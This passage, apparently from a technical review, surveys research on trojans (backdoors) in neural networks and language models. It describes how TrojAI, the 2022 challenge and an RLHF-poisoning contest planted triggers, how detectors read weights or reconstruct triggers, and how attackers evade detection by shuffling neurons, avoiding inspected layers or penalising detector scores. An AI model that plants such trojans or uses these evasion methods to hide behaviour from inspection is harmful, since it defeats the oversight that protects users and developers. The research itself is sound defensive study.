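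The trigger in LavaWorld changes the numbers that encode what the agent sees, multiplying them all by one constant and adding another. To do this to a real robot, an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the network.

Randomized LavaWorld removed that requirement by using a trigger that can occur naturally in the environment. Ashcraft and Karra call this an "in-distribution" trigger in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021). The software scatters the lava at random but always leaves a safe path. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which could appear by chance but rarely does. Once the agent sees the cross, the rewards stay reversed until the end of the attempt, and only the lava in the cross gives a reward. An attacker could activate this trojan by arranging objects in the world, without tampering with the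 agent's software.

Two later environments extended the idea. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a fork. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours that is out of sight by the time the agent chooses, so the agent must remember both the object and whether it saw the pattern. In the other environment, based on the Safety Gymnasium simulator, a small wheeled robot drives towards a target and avoids an obstacle while other objects wander around it. The robot heads for the obstacle instead if those objects flank or tail it in a certain formation.

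The team also tried to get an agent to develop hidden behaviour without planting it. They set up simple worlds in which an agent would benefit from behaving well while observed and badly afterwards, a pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Ordinary training never produced this pattern in the environments they tried, but they could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training.

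### "Mercury laboratory thermometer"

The triggers in the text rounds were single words or short phrases inserted somewhere in the input. For example, NIST trained the April 2021 sentiment classifiers on product reviews and planted trojans in half of the classifiers. Some triggers were odd combinations of words, which rarely turn up by accident but may be noticed by a reader. Others were common idioms. These look natural, but an innocent user may type one and set off the trojan.

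TrojAI did not build a text trigger, such as a writing style, that would be equivalent to the whole-image filter, so the text rounds can't show whether a detector would catch one.

The first round with large language models, in April 2024, used Llama 2, an openly available Meta model with 7 billion weights. NIST adjusted all the weights in half of the models and used LoRA for the rest, a method that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of additional weights. The test team wrote the trigger phrases by hand and trained the models to give a fixed reply to each.

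This made the trojans very easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A language model works by predicting the next word, and this phrase appeared repeatedly in the model's fine-tuning text but rarely in its earlier training. Given the word "mercury", the model always added "laboratory thermometer", so a detector only had to guess the first word. The fixed replies had the same weakness.

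A trojaned language model can leak its trigger because the trigger is text, and training the model on a repeated phrase also trains it to produce that phrase. A sign classifier can't leak its trigger this way because it outputs only labels, not images.

For later models, the team kept fixed triggers but made the response open-ended. It used another Llama model to write a second, trojaned answer to each instruction in OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers. In one version, the trojaned answer responds correctly to the question and then turns into an advertisement for a related, invented product. The trained models learned this general behaviour and wrote advertisements that were not in the training data and often fitted the user's question. A detector therefore had no memorised reply to look for.

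Reese and colleagues also describe a way to plant trojans without training, called model editing, which directly changes the few weights that link one idea to another. One such attack, BadEdit, needed only 15 ordinary examples and their altered versions, and its attack success rate was often near 100%. Keltin Grimes, a member of the test team, and his colleagues used editing to create trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of to particular words. TrojAI left out trojans built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design.

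### Staying close to a clean network

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 used simpler triggers than TrojAI but hid them more carefully. Mazeika and colleagues built 8,000 networks for the contest's detection and analysis tasks and its final round. The networks classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs or German traffic signs. The triggers are either rectangular patches of random pixels or patterns of random noise blended into the whole image. Each trigger makes the network assign a single target label to images of any class.

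The organisers initialised the trojaned networks with the weights of clean networks. They then added the trojan while penalising changes that would make the result look different from a clean network.

The organisers also trained each network to respond to its exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. Random patches can often set off an ordinary trojan, so a detector can expose it by trying a few. The extra training made the trojans much harder to detect. The best of three standard detectors had an AUC of 0.94 on conventional trojans in digit classifiers, but 0.74 on trojans made with the organisers' method. For the final round, the organisers trained another 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with trojans made by one of the top three attacks that entrants had submitted.

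### Poisoned human feedback

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, put trojans into the five models in the 2024 "Find the Trojan" contest at a different stage, by poisoning the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The usual method for this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the better of two answers and the model learns to give the kind of answers they prefer.

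The attack assumes that one of these people is malicious. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to the end of each and marks the harmful answer as the better one. Reversing the preference serves the same purpose as changing the label on the stop sign. However, the secret word, which is the trigger here, works on requests of every kind.

The organisers poisoned 25% of the data to make sure the trojans were strong. A real attacker would probably find it hard to control a quarter of a company's feedback, so these models are better for testing trigger searches than for judging how likely such an attack is. The five triggers differed in length and readability, and included "ILoveAppleJuice" and a string of digits and punctuation.

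To measure the effect, the organisers used a separate model that scores how safe an answer is, with higher scores for safer answers.

| Average safety score | No added text | Random text added | Trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 |
| Model 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 |
| Model 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 |
| Model 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 |
| Model 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 |

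All five triggers worked. Random text also made the answers less safe, by more than three points in model 1 but hardly at all in model 2. A drop in the score therefore doesn't prove that someone has found the trigger.

### Which models were good enough?

A trojaned model belongs in a collection only if it performs its normal task well and its trigger works. Karra and colleagues stated both conditions for classifiers but let the user choose the required attack success rate. For reinforcement learning, they let whoever writes the training and testing code define good performance, because different environments measure it differently.

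For the first three image rounds, NIST required more than 99% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with roughly 90% for the original BadNets sign detector. The programme had no single standard for all rounds, and NIST's catalogue entry for the rejected models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge leftovers*, gives no cut-offs for accuracy or attack success rate.

### From scratch or from a common ancestor

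A trojaned network can be trained from random weights or fine-tuned from an already trained network. This choice may affect detection as much as the choice of trigger does. Two networks trained from different random weights can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so comparing them weight by weight reveals little. Networks fine-tuned from the same reference model usually keep weights close to that model's, so a detector can subtract the reference weights and examine only what changed, including any changes from the trojan.

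Published accounts of TrojAI seem to disagree about how its models were trained. Reese and colleagues say the team trained models from scratch whenever possible, because this gave more varied models and a harder test for weight analysis. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most rounds, all models of a given architecture were fine-tuned from a common reference model.

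The two accounts mostly describe different rounds. Huster and colleagues tested their detector on seven rounds from 2022 and 2023. In five, the models recognised images or processed text and started from standard pretrained networks. The other two were the LavaWorld rounds, whose agents started from random weights. Reese and colleagues say that the early image models also started from random weights, and that the team later used pretrained models for object detection and for all the large language models. If "early" covers the four image rounds up to February 2021, the two accounts together show whether the models started from random or pretrained weights in 14 of the 27 rounds.

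| Rounds | Number of rounds | Models | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 to February 2021 | 4 | 5,759 | Random weights |
| LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld, 2023 | 2 | 1,528 | Random weights |
| Text processing, January 2022 and August 2023 | 2 | 1,410 | Pretrained models |
| Object detection, 2022 and 2023 | 2 | 918 | Pretrained models |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 1 | 720 | Pretrained models |
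| Large language models, 2024 | 3 | 194 | Pretrained models |

Eight of these 14 rounds fine-tuned pretrained models, and six trained models from scratch. Most of the models were still trained from scratch, because those six rounds contain 7,287 models and the other eight contain 3,242.

Huster and colleagues say that the Trojan Detection Challenge's networks started from random weights, whereas Mazeika and colleagues say that they fine-tuned the trojaned ones. Both can be right if the clean networks started from random weights and the trojaned networks started from clean ones. The collection would then have no single set of starting weights that a detector could subtract from each network's weights.

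Fine-tuning also changes the buyer's problem. The Army Research Office's original rules barred detectors from using an untampered copy, but when a model is fine-tuned from a public one, anyone can get the original. This access is realistic for the attack Reese and colleagues had in mind, in which someone downloads a popular model from Hugging Face, adds a trojan and uploads it again under a similar name. It is less realistic for a model that a supplier has built privately from scratch.

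Searchers had even more to compare in the 2024 contest, because all five models were derived from the same Llama 2 model and each has a different trigger. The two best entries looked for words whose internal representations differed most between the models. Rando and colleagues caution that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model, each poisoned differently.

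## Can a trojan be read from a model's weights alone?

A trojan can often be detected from the weights alone if the model is fairly small and the investigator has several dozen similar models already labeled as clean or trojaned. There is less evidence for large language models, and it is more mixed.

Weight analysis turns trojan detection into an ordinary classification problem. A network has too many weights to compare directly, so the investigator reduces each labelled model to a shorter list of numbers, called features. A classifier then learns which features tend to occur in trojaned models. To check a new model, the investigator computes its features and gets a score from the classifier.

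A check that reads only the weights doesn't run the suspect model, so it is usually quick and doesn't require guessing the trigger. Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, came close to this in an early NIST experiment. They removed parts of each network and measured how well the rest classified clean images. Their program labelled 69.73% of the models correctly in TrojAI's first round and 82.41% in the second, but it needed images and had to run every model several times.

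### From millions of weights to a few features

The simplest features are summary statistics. A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of each layer's weights, along with norms, which measure their overall size. The team also computed such statistics for single channels within a layer, to catch local changes that whole-layer statistics would hide.

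Singular values capture structure that these statistics miss. A layer's weights form a matrix that amplifies some input patterns more than others, and its singular values are the amounts of amplification along its main directions. The largest makes up 90% of the total if the values are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, but 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. A trojan links one trigger to one response, so it may make the largest value's share unusually high.

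Some detectors use the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the network's error around its trained weights. Its eigenvalues, called the Hessian spectrum, show whether the error curves sharply in many directions or only a few. This may help with deep networks, where a trojan's effects can spread thinly over many layers. However, measuring the error requires example inputs, so these detectors do not strictly rely on weights alone.

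ICSI's team fed its statistics and singular values to standard classifiers such as random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. The AUC was 0.99 on the PDF-malware and LavaWorld rounds and 0.95 on the question-answering round of August 2023, but only 0.75 on the object-detection round of February 2023. Scoring all the PDF models took about ten minutes, while scoring the object detectors took 34 hours because the team extracted far more features from them.

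Most of these features come with no explanation of why a trojan should affect them, but a method from UC San Diego has one. In an image classifier, the final layer has one row of weights for each class. A trojan that works on any image must send every kind of picture containing the trigger to the target class, so positive weights accumulate in that class's row. The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If five rows add up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 5.0, the result is 2.7/3.0, or 0.9, which makes the last class suspicious. The argument is weaker for a class-conditional trigger, which only has to redirect one kind of picture.

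### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues started from the idea that a trojaned network might have larger weights, because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. In the image round of September 2022, the average norm of a model's weights identified trojans no better than chance. But when they gave a random forest the norm of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) as a separate feature, it labelled 64% of unseen models correctly, so the norms did contain some information about trojans, though not as a simple increase in average size.

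They then tried using individual weights as features. A model may have a hundred million weights, but a round has only a hundred or so training models, so the weights must be selected carefully. They first fitted a classifier to each tensor separately and kept the 25 tensors whose classifiers did best on held-out models. Without this step, a word-embedding table with 20 million weights could crowd out a normalisation layer with 64, even if the small layer was more informative. Within the chosen tensors, they computed each weight's AUC for separating trojaned from clean models by itself, and kept the 1,000 weights with AUCs furthest from 0.5.

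The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each selected weight *x* by a learned coefficient *c*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)).

Geometrically, this draws a flat boundary through a space with 1,000 dimensions and puts the trojaned models on one side.

Huster and colleagues made the method more reliable with two adjustments. Where the models shared a reference model, they subtracted its weights, and they also divided each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone moves every model by the same amount, so it can't make clean and trojaned models easier to separate with a flat boundary. Subtracting before dividing lets the classifier compare the pattern of fine-tuning changes and ignore their size. For example, if fine-tuning changed two weights by 0.01 and 0.03 in one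 model and by 0.02 and 0.06 in another, the two models look the same after scaling. Without subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on the 2022 object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering.

The table shows the AUC of their standard version on the official test models, next to the best competing entry.

| TrojAI round | Task | Training models | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
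|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection, 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification, 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection, 2023 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | LavaWorld | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering, 2023 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while most competitors adapted their detectors to each one. That makes the five good results impressive, since they cover images, text and game-playing agents. The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. On Randomized LavaWorld, the cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than predicting 0.5 for every model.

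### Neurons in a different order

Models trained from random weights have no shared baseline for comparing their weights, and equivalent neurons can end up in different positions. The two toy networks below have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs. Network B is network A with the hidden neurons and their connections swapped.

| | Network A | Network B |
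|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron by neuron | 0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, −0.2 |
| Second layer | 0.7, −0.3 | −0.3, 0.7 |
| Output when both inputs are 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| First layer, sorted | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Second layer, sorted | −0.3, 0.7 | −0.3, 0.7 |

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, so a classifier that uses the first weight as a feature might get 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each tensor by size, so that the first feature is always the smallest weight. The classifier in effect learns from a very detailed description of how the weights are distributed.

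Sorting discards which weight belongs to which neuron. A network whose hidden neurons had the weights (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.2) would look identical to the two above after sorting, although its output would be 1.01. Whether sorting is worth this loss depends on the weights the models had when training began.

| Models | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, digits (MNIST) | No common reference | 0.54 | 0.87 |
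| 2022 challenge, photographs in 10 classes | No common reference | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, photographs in 100 classes | No common reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, German traffic signs | No common reference | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Common reference | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Common reference | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Common reference | 0.98 | 0.81 |

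Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order of a model's neurons, so sorting them discards useful information. How much this hurts detection is unclear. On the official test models of round 11, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, but on question answering, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

SRI International, another TrojAI contractor, built classifiers whose output cannot depend on the order of the neurons. On the PDF-malware models, the version that used raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, and the version that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues had 0.67. ICSI's much simpler statistics reached 0.99 on the same round. The raw-weight version needed so much memory that it could not process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a graphics card with 24 GB.

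### The failure on round 13

In the object-detection round of February 2023, the linear classifier's AUC of 0.52 was barely above chance, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 was much worse than guessing. Huster and colleagues attribute this to the training and test models having different triggers and coming from different distributions. Only one competitor got an AUC above 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion.

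A shortage of training models is a less convincing explanation. The round had about 40 models for each network architecture, but so did question answering, where the method scored 0.97. The weights also contained some usable signal, since ICSI's broader set of statistics reached 0.75.

The method can still work on a new trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing. Some networks had a checkerboard trigger and some had a faint watermark. They fitted the classifier to models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Round 13 probably changed more than the trigger, and its models were far more complex. A buyer is likely to face the harder case, because an attacker has no reason to use a trigger from a public collection.

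The method also needs enough labelled models. Huster and colleagues found that it generally takes about 50 of the same architecture, although 20 were enough for the clothing networks. The text round of January 2022 had 210 training models, but they were split across nine combinations of task and architecture. That left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Once the test partition was public, Huster and colleagues added its models to the training data and measured performance on the holdout partition. All nine classifiers then reached at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. Each had around 90 training models by then, so 50 is not enough everywhere. TrojAI's last language-model detection round had 11 training models in total, far fewer than this method needs.

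### The 2022 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge suited weight analysis much better. Its detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, divided equally into training, validation and test sets. The trojans were designed to be hard to find, and Mazeika and colleagues compared how the entries and three established detectors performed on them.

| Detector | AUC on test networks (%) |
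|---|---|
| Exness (winner) | 99.98 |
| QCRI | 99.96 |
| HRI | 99.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' query-based detector | 63.4 |
| ABS, which looks for neurons that respond abnormally | 62.9 |

If the winner's score covers all 1,000 test networks together, its detector misranked about 50 of the 250,000 pairs of clean and trojaned networks. The Exness team's main technique was simple. The team computed summary statistics for each layer's weights, joined them into one list and trained simple regression models on it. This worked well on the digit networks and both kinds of photograph network. The traffic-sign networks may have needed a different method, because most winning teams varied their methods by kind of network.

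Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method could work on networks with so many weights. They suggest that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. The mark could also be a by-product of how the organisers made these networks. However, a detector that used the weights directly also ranked first in the final round, where the trojans were designed by an entrant.

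### Does a larger model have more room to hide a trojan?

A trojan is harder to detect from the weights when a network has more of them than its task requires, because training can build the trojan out of many tiny changes, each too small to stand out. If the network needs all its weights, a trojan has to disturb some that the task depends on, which leaves clearer traces.

Some results fit this hypothesis. In the text round of January 2022, Huster and colleagues' classifier did better on the smaller question-answering models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the larger RoBERTa. ICSI's team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection was worse on larger models. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because larger models also yield more features, which take more training examples to learn from, and because trojans seem easier to detect in some architectures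 than in others.

The 2022 challenge included two sets of photograph classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on an easier task with 10 classes and the other on a harder task with 100. Without sorting the weights, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.71 for the easier task and 1.00 for the harder one, which fits the hypothesis. With sorting, it was 1.00 for both, so any trojans hidden in the spare capacity were still detectable. The digit networks had the lowest score after sorting, although they had only five layers. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since recognising digits is very easy, but it shows that size alone is a poor measure of spare capacity.

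Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make trojans easier to notice by training models no larger than their tasks require. This advice is hard to follow with general-purpose language models, which people choose because they can do many different tasks.

### Adapters for language models

Much of the 2026 work on language models examines LoRA adapters, the small files people use to share the weights that LoRA adds to a model. An adapter already contains the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base, so researchers don't need to subtract one model's weights from the other's. It also has few nonzero singular values, with at most 16 for each matrix it changes if its rank is 16, a common size.

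Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used four matrices from one layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. They computed five numbers for each matrix: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy of all the shares, the overall size of the change, and how extreme the largest individual weights were. Entropy is low when one singular value dominates (0.39 for the values 9, 0.5 and 0.5) and high when the values are similar (1.09 for 4, 3 and 3). They fed the resulting 20 numbers into a logistic regression.

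The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each classifier was trained on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, then correctly labelled all 100 adapters in a separate set of 50 clean and 50 trojaned ones. No single kind of feature worked as well; the best averaged an AUC of about 0.83 on Qwen and 0.82 on Gemma, though one reached 0.98 on Llama.

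The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar trojans. The method raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. On a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, that rate could mean thousands of clean adapters being wrongly flagged.

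Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a similar approach transferred badly between models. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the filter accept them. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the variation in the size of the weight changes across parts of the model was enough to separate clean from trojaned adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-weight version, the AUC of the same measure fell to 0.65. Random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

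Lelle's larger-model test had only four clean adapters, so the 0.65 is imprecise. The evidence that thresholds depend on rank is clearer. A cut-off chosen for rank-16 adapters caught no trojans at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A user can read the rank from the adapter's settings, but someone has to work out a suitable cut-off for each rank and base model. A detector that ran the adapters on test prompts kept working on the larger model without adjustment.

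*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model trained to read other models' weights. On one-layer models with about 2,000 weights, its AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.97, depending on the kind of attack and how the language model's own training began.

### Comparing a model with its base

An investigator who has the base model can sometimes learn what a trojan does without needing labelled examples of trojaned models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the base weights from five trojaned versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. They took the main directions of the difference at each layer and translated each one into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For a trojan that makes the model talk about whales, a good result would put "whale" near the top of the list.

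They trained one trojan in two ways and made a version of each model that hid its behaviour on ordinary text, which gave 12 cases. In 11 of them, their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in the top ten. They knew which words to look for, but a real investigator would have to pick the suspicious words out of the list.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One trojan switched off the model's refusals, and words such as "sorry" ranked high in its weight difference. In the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high in the control, so treating them as evidence of a trojan would have been a false alarm. They were a sign only that fine-tuning had affected refusals, as harmless safety training also does.

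An attacker can defeat this comparison by shuffling the neurons, as in the toy networks above. The model behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the base now gives large differences everywhere. The investigator could probably undo a simple shuffle by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the base model. An attacker can also hide the trojan from this method by training only the matrices that take in information and leaving those that pass on results unchanged.

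In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to recover the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a certain word, the changes to the early layers should affect that word more than others. For each word or word fragment *k* in the vocabulary, Khilar multiplied the weight change Δ*W* by *x*(*k*), the base model's internal representation of *k*, and measured the size of the result, *s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖.

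These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same words. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore used a handful of clean fine-tuned models to calculate the average score and standard deviation for each word. If "ledger" scores 12, and its average is 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is four standard deviations above average. If "the" scores 40, and its average is 39 with a standard deviation of 2, it is only half a standard deviation above average, so "ledger" ranks first despite its lower raw score.

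In tests on two small language models, both with well under a billion weights, the top-ranked word was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary trojans. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 candidates. Producing the ranking involved running the base model but not the suspect model. All the trojans had the same simple effect of making the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city.

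Khilar then attacked the method. Keeping the trojan out of the first 13 layers and filling those layers with random noise of a normal size reduced the method's success to 0 out of 8, while the triggers still worked every time. An attacker who knew the formula could also defeat the method by penalising a high score for the trigger during training. This worked in both designs tested and did not weaken the trojan. Even when the method works, the changes it detects may not be what makes the trojan run, because the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values.

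## Can the hidden trigger be reconstructed?

Researchers can often find an input that makes a trojaned model misbehave, which may be enough to show that something is wrong with it. Recovering the trigger the attacker planted is much harder, especially in language models.

Trigger inversion searches for a small input change that causes a suspicious shift in the model's behaviour. It takes far more computing than weight analysis, but its basic form needs only the suspect model and some ordinary inputs. It can also give a buyer something to test, such as a patch to paste onto new pictures.

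### The smallest patch for each label

Neural Cleanse set the pattern for later methods. It describes a candidate trigger with a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The altered picture is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ.

For each label *t*, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

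average error(*x*′, *t*) + λ × |*m*|.

The error is low when the network gives the altered pictures the label *t*, |*m*| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how much each changed pixel adds to the total. If λ is 0.01, a 24-pixel patch that leaves an error of 0.05 gives a total of 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29. A 200-pixel patch that lowers the error to 0.01 gives 0.01 + 2.00 = 2.01. The program minimizes the total, so the small patch is the better solution. It finds such patches by following the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the total.

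The program then compares the labels. These invented figures are for a sign classifier with a trojan that targets "speed limit":

| Label | Pixels needed | Distance from the median (205) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 210 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Warning | 190 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Yield | 205 | 0 | 0.0 |
| No entry | 220 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Speed limit | 24 | 181 | 8.1 |

The median distance is 15. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each distance by the result, 22.2, to get each label's index. It flags any label that needs an unusually small patch and has an index above 2. If "speed limit" needed 150 pixels, its index would still be 2.5 and it would be flagged, although a clean model can have a weak spot that size.

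A class-conditional trigger can force the program to search every pair of source and target classes. For a classifier with 25 classes, that means 600 searches instead of 25.

### Making the search faster and more selective

TrojAI's teams first tried to make reconstruction faster. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, works on one label at a time and repeatedly chooses which to work on next. It favours labels whose patches are already small or shrinking fast, but chooses partly at random so that it can return to a label that started badly. In one TrojAI model, the true target had the smallest patch after the first round of optimisation, but in another, many other labels had smaller patches until the fifth round. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods that searched every label.

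Gradient searches also tend to produce scattered specks unlike a planted polygon. SRI's TopoTrigger penalises candidates made of many separate pieces and repeats the search, rewarding a different result each time. A small network then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect. This network has to be trained on labelled models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number. TopoTrigger therefore relies on training collections more than inversion usually does.

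Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, tries to discard false alarms. It compares the features that a candidate trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes, and rejects the candidate if they are mostly the same. Suppose two people's faces differ only in the nose. A candidate trigger that makes the model mistake one person for the other by changing the nose features probably reflects the ordinary difference between them.

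Object detectors give a scanner more possibilities to search, because a trigger can affect any of many boxes. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in the August 2022 round, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN starts with a few likely pairs of victim and target classes, runs a short search on all the boxes, and continues only with the boxes where confidence in the target class is rising. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon. These steps reduced scanning time to a few hundred seconds.

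ODSCAN has to distinguish real triggers from patches that happen to fool a clean detector. Success rate alone can't separate them, because patches on clean detectors can succeed more than half the time, and ODSCAN's imperfect reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks the model's confidence in each altered box. It was the inversion method that reached an AUC of 0.93 on the February 2023 round, where Huster and colleagues' weight classifier scored 0.52.

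Other methods don't assume the trigger is a patch. FeatureRE searches for a trigger's effect on the network's internal features, so it can find some triggers that restyle a whole image. TIJO searches for image and text triggers together, to detect trojans that need both. On a set of models that answer questions about pictures, it raised the AUC for detecting these trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

An attacker can also make the search harder. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington found that inputs close to a planted trigger often have much the same effect as the trigger, which helps a gradient search find it. Their attack, GRASP, changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger so that the gradient no longer leads to it, while the trojan still works.

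### Searching for words

Words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixel values can, which makes it difficult to search for a text trigger. PICCOLO gets around this by replacing an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the probabilities until the model tends to give the wrong answer. The result is usually a blend of words that can't be entered as text, so PICCOLO takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

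DBS, by many of the same researchers, is meant to turn the blend into real words. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring word. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word 0.993. DBS starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it, because starting low would trap the search on the first plausible word.

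The Purdue team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, including those from three TrojAI text rounds, and obtained AUCs of around 0.9. It finished first in two of those rounds. These scores measure how well PICCOLO detects trojans. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger phrase, so a buyer might still not know what to filter out.

### Was inversion TrojAI's best approach?

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. Their table lists AUCs for inversion methods in 17 of the 27 rounds.

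| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | | |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | |
| Name recognition, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | |
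| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | | | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | | |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | | | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | | | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | | | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | | | 0.71 |
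| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

The best team reached at least 0.90 in 15 of these rounds. Purdue's scores were very steady across images, text and object detection. Inversion also performed well in the second object-detection round, where weight analysis did badly, and it can work with the very small training partitions that TrojAI used later.

Some of the table's best scores come from methods other than inversion. SRI's LavaWorld detector measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in its observations, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger. In the September 2022 image round, Huster and colleagues' weight classifier scored 0.99, while inversion scored 0.86. The table also has no entry for TrojAI's last language-model detection round. The ranking is fair for text classifiers and object detectors,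 but less well supported for the programme as a whole.

### The right label in the wrong place

TrojAI scored detectors on how well they could tell whether a model had a trojan. Two tracks of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge instead used only networks with trojans. Entrants had to name the trojan's target label in one track and mark the location and shape of its trigger in the other.

| Entry | Target label correct (%) | Overlap with true trigger (%) |
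|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6 | 28.4 |
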